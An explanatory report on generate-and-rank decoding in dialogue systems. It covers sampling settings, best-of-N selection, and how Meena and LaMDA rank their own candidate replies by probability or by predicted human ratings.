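# Generate-and-rank decoding in dialogue systems: sampling many replies and letting the same model choose

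## How a chatbot can draft many replies before showing one

In generate-and-rank decoding, a chatbot writes several complete drafts of its reply to each user message, discards any that look unsafe, scores the rest and shows only the one with the highest score. The user normally doesn't know there were other drafts. In the self-judging form, a single language model both writes and scores the drafts. Its scores are guesses at how good or how harmful readers would find each one.

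### From probabilities to a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text. Google Cloud's developer guide *Adjust parameter values* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks one token, which is called decoding, and appends it to the text. It runs the model again and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

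Suppose a user who can't sleep asks what to drink, and the chatbot's reply so far is "Try some warm". Suppose also that only three words can come next: "milk" with probability 60%, "tea" with 30% and "gravy" with 10%. The software could always choose the most probable word, "milk", which is called greedy decoding. Or it could draw a word at random according to these probabilities, which would produce "gravy" about one time in ten.

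Two settings adjust the draw. Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. If $u_i$ is the model's number for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

This amounts to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$ the software squares the probabilities, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

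| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 78% | 60% | 47% | 67% |
| tea | 20% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| gravy | 2% | 10% | 19% | 0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, "milk" approaches certainty and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and a reply of ordinary length takes a hundred or more draws. Each draw affects the probabilities for all the later ones. Once the model has drawn "gravy", it has to continue from that word, and the rest of the reply may well be a defence of gravy. Two runs on the same message can therefore produce quite different replies.

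The usefulness of a model's replies can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models answered 497 prompts five times each at temperature 0.7, which gave 22,334 judged responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 44% of the variance in usefulness, and another 24% came from particular models suiting particular prompts. Variation among a model's five replies to the same prompt accounted for 25%, over three times the 7.4% that came from some models being better on average.

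How much replies to the same prompt vary depends on the task and the model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 10.56% to 33.70% of variance arises within one model and prompt, based on a single task (thinking up uses for plastic bottles). Gemini 3 Pro's rank stayed nearly the same from sample to sample, while Grok 4.1's changed a lot. Safety also varies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often refuse a harmful request in one run and comply with it in another.

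### Why not just take the likeliest words?

Replacing random draws with a search for the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the classic demonstration, in which GPT-2, then a leading model, continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The text was generated with beam search, a method that keeps several partial texts in parallel and looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability. The output named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over. The paper also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, which makes further repetition more likely. Even without loops, the highest-probability texts tended to be generic and awkward. In text written by people, the probability the model assigns to each word varies sharply, with predictable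 words next to surprising ones.

Models newer than GPT-2 still sometimes get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that all the open reasoning models tested on contest mathematics looped at low temperatures, and that one small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, did so in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding. For very long texts, *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports loop rates of 95–100% at temperature 1 across the sampling rules in one comparison. A repetition penalty cut this to 27–38%, but the judged quality of the writing barely changed. Loops were already rare on a writing benchmark where the models could stop when they were done, which is closer to what happens in chat. A modern chatbot that always takes the top word is more likely to be bland than to loop.

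Unrestricted sampling has the opposite problem, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get picked fairly often. Top-k sampling removes the tail, but no single $k$ suits every position because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds. Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a fixed total probability.

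None of these settings measures whether a particular reply is good, so the system also needs a way to evaluate each reply after generating it.

### The procedure

A candidate is one complete draft reply that the system has sampled but not shown to the user, and $N$ is the number of candidates for one turn of the conversation. Generate-and-rank then goes like this:

1. Take the context: the conversation so far, including the user's latest message and any standing instructions from the developer.
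2. Sample $N$ candidates from the model, each independently and from the same context, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the safety filter, which removes candidates that look unsafe. (If it removes all of them, the system needs some fallback.)
4. Have the judge, meaning whatever assigns the scores, score each remaining candidate.
5. Show the candidate with the highest score and discard the others. Only the winner becomes part of the context for the next turn.

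Google's LaMDA chatbot worked in this order, as Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) describe in *LaMDA*. The method doesn't require the filter. Without it, the method is called best-of-N, which means picking the highest-scoring of $N$ samples. Almost anything can serve as the scorer. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists majority votes, reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and verifiers among the options.

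Agents, which take actions on a computer instead of sending messages, now use the same method. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) drew 4 or 8 candidate actions per turn at temperature 1.0 and had a second model pick one to carry out. Accuracy on long tasks in a computer terminal rose by 5–10%. With only two candidates, the results were about the same as with one. But in every setup, the model that picked the action was stronger than the one that proposed it. The two selecting models could solve around 82% and 88% of the tasks on their own, compared with 47% and 73% for the two proposing models. The study is therefore decent evidence that a strong model can improve a weaker model's results by choosing among its candidates, but it is much weaker evidence about a model choosing among its own.

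Developers who rent a model over the internet have lost some of the controls that step 2 traditionally relied on. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and its Gemini 3 models don't support the option that used to return several drafts for one request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature or top-k can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Developers can still send the same request $N$ times and rank the replies, but the provider's settings determine how much those replies vary. People who run open-weight models on their own machines keep full control, though the advice they get on settings is sometimes confusing. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, PhilippeEiffel noted that the documentation for one Qwen3.6 model recommends a top-k of 20 in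 one place and 40 in another for the same use.

### How a model can judge its own drafts

There are three main ways to get a score for a candidate out of the model that wrote it:

- By its probability for the text. The model has already computed a probability for every token it wrote, and combining these shows how expected the whole reply was. Google's Meena chatbot ranked its candidates this way in 2020.
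- By ratings it was trained to predict. People label many replies as safe or unsafe, sensible or not, and further training teaches the model to output such labels for new replies, as in LaMDA.
- By answering a prompted question. The system pastes the candidate into a new prompt and asks the model, in ordinary language, how good the reply is or which of two is better.

"The same model" can write and judge replies in several ways. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In the strictest case, the same weights do the same job for both, as when the system ranks replies by the probabilities it calculated while writing them. The judge can also be the writer's weights after fine-tuning, a short additional round of training that adds a skill at rating that the original model may have lacked. Or it can be a second copy of the unchanged weights with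 a different prompt, such as one that tells it to act as a strict reviewer and leaves out the writer's instructions. This report counts all of these as self-judging because the judge gets most or all of its knowledge and habits from the same training as the writer.

A model can improve on its own output partly because judging a reply is a different task from writing one. The model generates a reply one token at a time and normally can't revise earlier tokens, but it judges the reply only once it is complete. It can then easily mark down a draft that starts well but contradicts itself in the last sentence.

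### Proxy score and true quality

The judge's number is a proxy score, meant to estimate the reply's true quality (roughly, how good it is for the person who asked) or its true safety. The system can't observe either when it chooses a reply. Researchers approximate true quality afterward, usually with human ratings or a stronger model, and compare it with the proxy score.

Choosing the best reply depends only on whether the judge ranks the candidates for a single message correctly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, the best of which has a true quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice is effectively random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge's scores could still correlate well with true quality across a whole dataset if it gave high marks on easy prompts and low marks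 on hard ones.

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good. If one reply in five is excellent, a single draw is excellent 20% of the time, while a batch of eight contains at least one excellent reply 83% of the time. The user sees that reply only if the model selects it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that, for best-of-N in general, extra samples help only if they are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

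More candidates also give the judge more chances to make a bad mistake. Suppose one reply in a hundred has a flaw the judge can't detect and a feature it overrates, so it always gets the top score. A chatbot that shows its first draft will show such a reply 1% of the time. With 4 candidates the figure is about 4%, and with 40 it is about 33%, because one such reply anywhere in the batch wins. Real errors are rarely this simple, but there is evidence for the general problem. The judges tested in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) were less accurate when picking a verified answer from a group with 4 to 7 flawed alternatives than when scoring it against one alternative at a time.

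A large $N$ doesn't always backfire. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single response, as measured by an independent grader, grew from 7.8 points at $N = 4$ to 17.2 points at $N = 40$. But their judges were separate models that scored each answer against a checklist written for that question, and a chatbot in an open conversation has no such checklist.

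### Revising or retraining instead

The system could also write one draft and improve it. In Self-Refine, which Niu and colleagues describe, the model alternates between criticising its reply and rewriting it. Revision can repair a reply when none of $N$ drafts would have been good, which selection can't do. But the rewrites have to happen in sequence, while the $N$ drafts can be generated in parallel, and an early mistake may remain after every rewrite. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of revision, guided by a judge, improved the average score in all eight of their settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. That range overlaps with the gains from best-of-N, so selection isn't obviously the better use of computation.

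The other alternative is to train the model so that its first draft is good. With generate-and-rank, the model has to write roughly $N$ times as much on every turn, and judge the drafts too, for as long as the chatbot runs. Training takes a lot of computation once, and afterwards each reply needs only one draft. But it requires access to the weights, which people who rent a model often don't have. Training also leaves some chance variation between drafts. The 25% of variance between draws in the personalisation experiment came from models whose developers had already finished training them.

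## Sampling the candidates and ranking them by probability

Because a model's drafts vary by chance, drawing more of them raises the odds of getting a good one. If a single draft is good with probability $p$ and the system draws $N$ drafts independently, they are all bad with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability that at least one is good is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.2$, the probability is 20% with one draft, 67% with 5 and 99% with 20. The second draft adds 16 percentage points, while the twentieth adds 0.3.

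These figures assume that the judge always picks out a good draft and that $p$ is the same for every message. Suppose a model's drafts are good 40% of the time for half of all messages and never good for the other half. The average is still 20%, but 20 drafts now yield a good one for only about 50% of messages, because drawing more samples doesn't help when the model has no chance of answering well.

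Near-duplicate drafts cause the same problem. If a model writes almost the same reply every time, its 20 drafts are either all good or all bad, so they are no more likely to include a good reply than a single draft. The effective $N$ is the number of different drafts that would give the same chance of success. Twenty drafts that amount to five distinct replies, each in four slightly different wordings, have an effective $N$ of about 5, which lowers the chance of success from 99% to 67%.

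### Sample-and-rank in Meena

Google's Meena chatbot is the classic case of a model ranking its own candidate replies by probability. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. It was trained only to predict the next token, without human ratings of its replies.

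For each turn, Meena sampled 20 candidates at temperature 0.88 and showed the most probable one. The paper's example lists use length-normalised log-likelihood, which is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P}{n}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the whole reply given the conversation and $n$ is its number of tokens. Since $\log P$ is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, the score is their average. It can't rise above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more predictable reply.

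Adiwardana and colleagues illustrated the method with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search, which looks directly for the most probable text, returned ten replies containing about two ideas. Three were variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and the other seven on "I don't like the ocean. I love it." The ten sampled replies were much more varied. One praised swimming, another mentioned the smell, and another falsely claimed that Meena had moved to Hawaii to study marine biology.

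The ranking of the sampled replies is less impressive. The model put a reply that gives "it doesn't have anything in it" as a reason for liking the ocean first, ahead of the one about a marine biologist. The printed scores also can't be the per-token averages that the caption describes. They range from −12.98 to −17.90, but guessing uniformly among Meena's 8,000 or so tokens would average about −9 per token, and a trained model's samples should score far better than that. The scores may still order the list correctly, but they can't be meaningfully compared with the beam-search scores, which range from −1.70 to −3.31.

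Adiwardana and colleagues introduced the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) to measure the quality of replies. Crowd workers decide whether a reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, because it would fit many other messages. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

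The specificity question matters because bland replies can score well on sensibleness alone. The researchers built a trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%. SSA is still fairly noisy and narrow. Workers agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, and SSA doesn't measure whether a reply is kind or helpful.

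The test had two versions. In the static one, chatbots replied to 1,477 fixed conversation openings of one to three turns. In the interactive one, people chatted with each bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns.

Adiwardana and colleagues tried $N = 1$, 20 and 400 on the static test. Going from one draft to 20 raised SSA by about 10 percentage points. Going to 400 made the replies less sensible and brought diminishing returns in specificity. One likely reason is that the most probable of 400 drafts starts to resemble what beam search finds. Selecting too hard on an imperfect score is also a more general problem.

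The remaining improvements came from changing the candidates, with $N$ still at 20:

| System | Interactive SSA |
|---|---|
| Meena, sampling from the whole vocabulary at temperature 0.88 | 72% |
| Meena, top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1 | 74% |
| Meena, as above, plus a rule against repetition | 79% |
| People | 86% |

The repetition rule addressed a failure that probability ranking had left in place. In about a third of the interactive conversations, Meena began to repeat itself toward the end. In one, it kept telling the user that it would love to go to Japan, even after the user asked whether it was lying. The rule compares each candidate with earlier turns and removes those that share a long sequence of words with one of them. (The 79% version also ran with a safety layer, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the rule's effect.)

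Ranking by probability does little to remove repeated text, and may even favor it, because repeated text is predictable. The 10-point gain from ranking probably came mostly from filtering out nonsense, since a draft that contains an absurd word gets a low probability. Current models write far less nonsense, so this kind of ranking has less to filter out.

### Why probability is a weak judge

Ranking by total probability favours short replies, because each token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one. For example, a two-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a log-likelihood of −2.4, while a twenty-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a log-likelihood of −7.1. The short reply ranks higher, even though the model assigned each of its tokens a lower probability.

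Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result, to −1.2 against −0.36. But the average can favour long replies, because many probable tokens can offset a few improbable ones. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that average log-probability favoured longer answers to mathematics problems. It also tended to score responses highly when they never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself or rambled.

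Ranking by probability also favours generic replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles and asked it "How old are you?" Its top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-likelihood of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. It gave the same top reply when asked for its name. In tests on film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of the standard model's output.

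Part of the reason is that "I don't know" fits almost any question and is common in the training data. Specific answers also split the probability among themselves. Even if nine in ten people give their name when asked, that 90% is divided among thousands of names, so a single evasive phrase can be more probable than any one name.

### Asking how well the reply predicts the message

Li and colleagues' remedy was to penalise replies that are likely whatever the user wrote. If $m$ is the message and $r$ is the reply, the system picks the candidate with the highest value of

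$$\log p(r \mid m) - \lambda \log p(r)$$

Here $p(r \mid m)$ is the usual probability of the reply given the message, $p(r)$ is its probability without any message, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, a measure of how much more likely each makes the other. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log p(r) = \log p(r \mid m) + \log p(m) - \log p(m \mid r)$$

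Substituting this into the first formula, and dropping $\log p(m)$ because it's the same for every candidate, leaves

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(r \mid m) + \lambda \log p(m \mid r)$$

The new term, $p(m \mid r)$, measures how well someone could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, whereas "I don't know" could follow nearly anything. Suppose the log-likelihood of "How old are you?" is −4 given "Twenty-five" and −8 given "I don't know". With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the forward scores above, "Twenty-five" scores −2.8 and "I don't know" scores −4.4, so the informative answer now ranks first.

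To calculate the new term, Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. They generated a long list of candidates with beam search, then reranked it using both models and a term for length. On Twitter conversations, the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to total words generated rose from 10.7% to 27.0%. Crowd workers preferred the reranked replies to the standard model's by a small but statistically significant margin, but the researchers had told them to prefer more specific replies, which favored the method.

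Reranking can only choose from the candidates on the list. The film-subtitle model's candidates were mostly dull, so reranking them increased variety much less than applying the penalty during generation. But penalising $p(r)$ during generation also penalises fluent language, and Li and colleagues had to limit the penalty to the first few words to keep the replies grammatical.

### Self-certainty

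Log-likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually drew. Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which uses the whole distribution at each position:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, given the prompt $x$ and the reply so far. The formula measures how far the distribution at each position is from uniform, then averages over the reply. The result is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens.

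In the earlier example with milk at 60%, tea at 30% and gravy at 10%, self-certainty at that position is 0.24. With 98%, 1% and 1%, it would be 1.98. The value is 0.24 whichever word the model draws, so drawing "gravy" lowers the score only if it leaves the model less certain about what comes next. Kang and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which a mistake in the first step lowered self-certainty in the later steps too, even though the calculations there were correct.

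In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, self-certainty was the only probability-based measure whose accuracy on one mathematics benchmark kept improving up to $N = 64$ samples. The others levelled off or declined after 16. On MATH, another benchmark, accuracy was 48.0% with greedy decoding and 56.7% when selecting from 64 samples by self-certainty, but a simple majority vote over the final answers reached 63.4%.

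A chatbot usually can't take a majority vote, because replies to an open question rarely match. Self-certainty can still rank them, and it beat greedy decoding at writing code with both models tested. But the experiments covered only mathematics and code, and a model can be certain about the next token while writing a dull or inconsiderate reply. For chat, self-certainty is promising for filtering out confused drafts, but there is little evidence so far that it finds the best one.

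### How much today's drafts differ

Developers now usually train chatbots further on human preferences between replies, which tends to make the drafts more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings. Identical texts score 1, and replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

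More randomness didn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues also sampled at temperature 2 with min-p, a rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, and 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so adding a second model may bring less variety than hoped.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found almost the same average similarity, 0.805, with newer models. But they argue that unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. There is still a real excess of similarity, by a factor of two to three, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. Neither paper has a usable sample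 of human replies, so we can't tell from them whether people would be more varied.

Counting ideas is more informative for generate-and-rank. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. If idea $i$ has share $q_i$, the effective number of ideas is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

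which equals 3 when three ideas are equally common. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, it was 1.86, and 85.1% of those responses used a river.

If one model had that river share, five drafts would all be rivers 45% of the time, and 20 drafts only 4% of the time. With a large $N$, the drafts would therefore usually include an alternative, but ranking by probability might well put a river first anyway, wasting the added variety. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so drafts on a typical topic would probably vary more.

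### Where the variety went, and how to get some back

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety partly to the annotators who compare replies for preference training. They tend to favour familiar-sounding text, and training on their choices pushes the model toward it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 study of the Olmo 3 models, compared 13 models on 15 tasks and found that the same training method could preserve or destroy variety depending on the data. The loss was in the weights, which may explain why changing the sampling settings restores so little variety.

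Rewording the prompt is easy to try. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and they didn't measure whether the replies stayed as good.

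Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several replies at once, each with a stated probability, and then draws from that list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." Because the earlier jokes are in the model's context, it can avoid repeating them. The stated probabilities may not add much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for many answers at once.

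In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) instead had a model without instruction training write the candidates and an instruction-trained model select one without editing it. This pairing gave the best overall mix of accuracy and variety in their experiments. But their goal was to imitate human users, who are allowed to be vague or unhelpful, and an assistant built this way would need much stricter selection.

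The model can also write its drafts one after another. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe sequential sampling for translation. The model translates a text, then tries seven more times to improve on its latest version, and the system ranks all eight. Unlike ordinary revision, this keeps the earlier versions in case a later one is worse. In a test with GPT-4o-mini across six target languages, sequential sampling beat both ranking independent drafts and taking the last revision. The advantage may not carry over to conversation, where "better" is less clearly defined than in translation and a second attempt could just be longer.

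### What the extra drafts cost

Sampling 20 drafts can take less than 20 times the computation of sampling one, because the model's internal results for the conversation are the same for every draft and can be reused. If the conversation so far is 3,000 tokens long and each reply is 200, 20 separate requests would process the conversation 20 times, for 60,000 tokens, and write another 4,000. A system that stores the results processes the 3,000 tokens once, and only the number of tokens written grows with $N$.

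The model can also generate the drafts in parallel. To produce a token, the hardware has to load the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. It can load them once and compute the next token for all 20 drafts, so generating 20 drafts may take only a little longer than generating one. But each draft needs its own working memory, which a busy service could otherwise use for other customers.

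The main drawback for the user is the wait. A chatbot that writes a single draft can display words as it generates them, but a generate-and-rank system has to finish and score its drafts before it can show anything. The wait is even longer if the system samples the drafts one at a time.

Early rejection reduces the number of tokens the system generates. If each of the 20 drafts would run to 200 tokens, dropping 15 of them after 50 tokens cuts the total from 4,000 to 1,750. However, the system has to judge those drafts by their openings, so it may reject a reply that starts with a dull sentence but would have ended well.

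The compute needed for scoring depends on the method. Log-likelihood and self-certainty add almost none because the model computes the probabilities anyway, while Li and colleagues' method needs an extra pass over each candidate. Prompted comparisons can take more compute than generating the candidates. Wu and colleagues compared every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls for eight candidates and 240 for sixteen. They had two pools of eight, one from each of two models, and kept the total to 142 by comparing only the winner of each pool with the candidates in the other.

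### Parallel sampling in commercial products

AI companies have described parallel sampling in their systems, though mostly in brief. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported an experiment that used computation equivalent to 256 independent samples per question, with a trained scoring model to choose among them. This method scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic also mentioned that majority voting or a second copy of Claude could make the choice. The released product didn't include parallel sampling.

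Google and OpenAI brought parallel computation to paying users in August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 pro. Google said that Deep Think generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them as well as choose among them. OpenAI said little about GPT-5 pro beyond its use of parallel computation. Neither launch announcement gave the number of drafts or the rule for choosing among them. Of the three companies, Anthropic described selection most clearly. Its experiment used a scorer trained for that purpose instead of the raw probability of the text.

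## Training one model both to write and to rate replies

A reply's probability measures how expected it is, but chatbot developers care more about how readers would judge it. Google's LaMDA, which followed Meena in 2022, is the clearest published example of a chatbot that learned to predict this. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. At first it used Meena's method, drawing 16 candidates and ranking them by log-likelihood and length. Google then trained the same model to predict people's ratings of replies and used these predictions to choose among the candidates.

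### Ratings as text

A language model predicts tokens, so Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications*, turned each human rating into a token at the end of a conversation. One of their training examples is:

`What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1`

RESPONSE marks the start of the reply, SENSIBLE is the quality being rated, and 1 means that people found the reply sensible. The same exchange also appears with INTERESTING 0 at the end, because "not much" is not an interesting reply, and with UNSAFE 0, which means the reply is safe.

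Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the correct rating is 1 and the model gave it a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 90%, it is 0.11. Normally every token in a training text adds to the loss, but in the examples that teach LaMDA to rate replies, only the rating does. These examples don't train LaMDA to predict the reply's words, so it can learn from a rude or nonsensical reply without becoming more likely to write one. In the examples that teach LaMDA to write, the text ends with the reply, and only the reply's tokens add to the loss.

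To rate a new candidate, the system adds the name of a quality to it and looks up the probability of the desired rating as the next token. If the model gives "1" a probability of 91% after SENSIBLE, then P(sensible) is 0.91. For safety, the system looks up the probability of "0" after UNSAFE.

These ratings need very little computation. For a 3,000-token conversation and a 200-token candidate, a separate judge model would need to process all 3,200 tokens. LaMDA has already processed them while writing the candidate, so each rating takes only a few more tokens.

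### The selection rule

LaMDA first drops every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It then shows the remaining candidate with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight of three because it worked well on all their measures.

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" The system draws three candidates and the safety threshold is 0.80 (all the numbers here are invented):

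| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slip it a sleeping pill. The whole street will thank you." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 4.28 |
| "That sounds annoying." | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3.09 |
| "Ask them to bring it in at night. Mine stopped barking once it slept in the kitchen." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

The sleeping pill reply has the highest score, but the filter removes it before the ranking. The reply about the kitchen then ranks above "That sounds annoying", which would have ranked first on sensibleness alone.

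### Where the ratings came from

For the quality ratings, crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about any topic they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other workers rated each of LaMDA's replies, and a reply counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said it was. Interestingness, which was not part of Meena's ratings, covers replies that are witty, insightful or unexpected, or that would probably catch someone's attention. The paper gives the number of turns as 121,000 in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because the smaller figure leaves out the workers' own turns.

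To collect safety data, people held 8,000 conversations of 5 to 10 turns. Some were ordinary chats, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others people tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, such as not encouraging violence and not giving medical or financial advice. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three saw no violation. About 86% of the 48,348 labelled replies were safe.

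If a worker didn't find a reply sensible, it was automatically labeled not specific, and if it wasn't specific, it was labeled not interesting. If the model predicted these labels perfectly, a candidate could only score 0, 3, 4 or 5, and any positive weights would put the candidates in the same order. The weight of three on sensibleness therefore only matters when the model is unsure. A candidate with a P(sensible) 10 points lower than a rival's then needs 30 more points of specificity and interestingness combined to match the rival's score.

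The labels also don't show how much the workers disagreed. A reply gets the same label whether three or all five of the workers found it sensible, so a P(sensible) of 0.9 is the estimated probability that a majority of raters would approve, not the share of readers who would. Thoppilan and colleagues didn't study how the workers disagreed, and they note that the safety objectives were written for American society.

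### Results by model size

Thoppilan and colleagues tested quality on the 1,477 conversation openings from Meena's static test. For safety, they used 1,458 turns from provocative conversations that they had kept out of the training data. Human raters judged the replies, and the table gives the percentage that passed:

| Model | Parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
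| Before fine-tuning | 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
| Before fine-tuning | 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 |
| Before fine-tuning | 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| Quality and safety fine-tuning only | 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
| Finished LaMDA | 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |
| Finished LaMDA | 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 |
| Finished LaMDA | 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

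The finished LaMDA was also trained to look up facts, which barely changed its scores on these four measures. The smallest finished LaMDA scored higher on all four than the largest model without fine-tuning, despite having about one seventieth as many parameters. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with nearly 58 days on 1,024 chips for its original training.

Size still helped with sensibleness, which rose by 10.5 points between the smallest and largest finished models. Thoppilan and colleagues write that scaling combined with fine-tuning also significantly improves safety, but the table supports this only weakly, because the two models' safety scores differ by 1.4 points, which could plausibly be chance in a test of this size.

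### How much of the gain came from ranking?

These results are often easy to read as evidence for self-judging, but the quality and safety fine-tuning changed three things at once. It added the safety filter, and it replaced ranking by probability with ranking by predicted ratings. It also changed how the model writes. Google used LaMDA's own ratings to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of its original training conversations, and then trained LaMDA to write replies like those. (Training on self-selected text is a method in its own right.)

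The full results in the appendix don't separate these changes. The only intermediate version listed, with quality and safety fine-tuning, includes all three. To isolate the effect of ranking, Google could have shown a random candidate from the fine-tuned model, or used the fine-tuned model to rank candidates from the original model.

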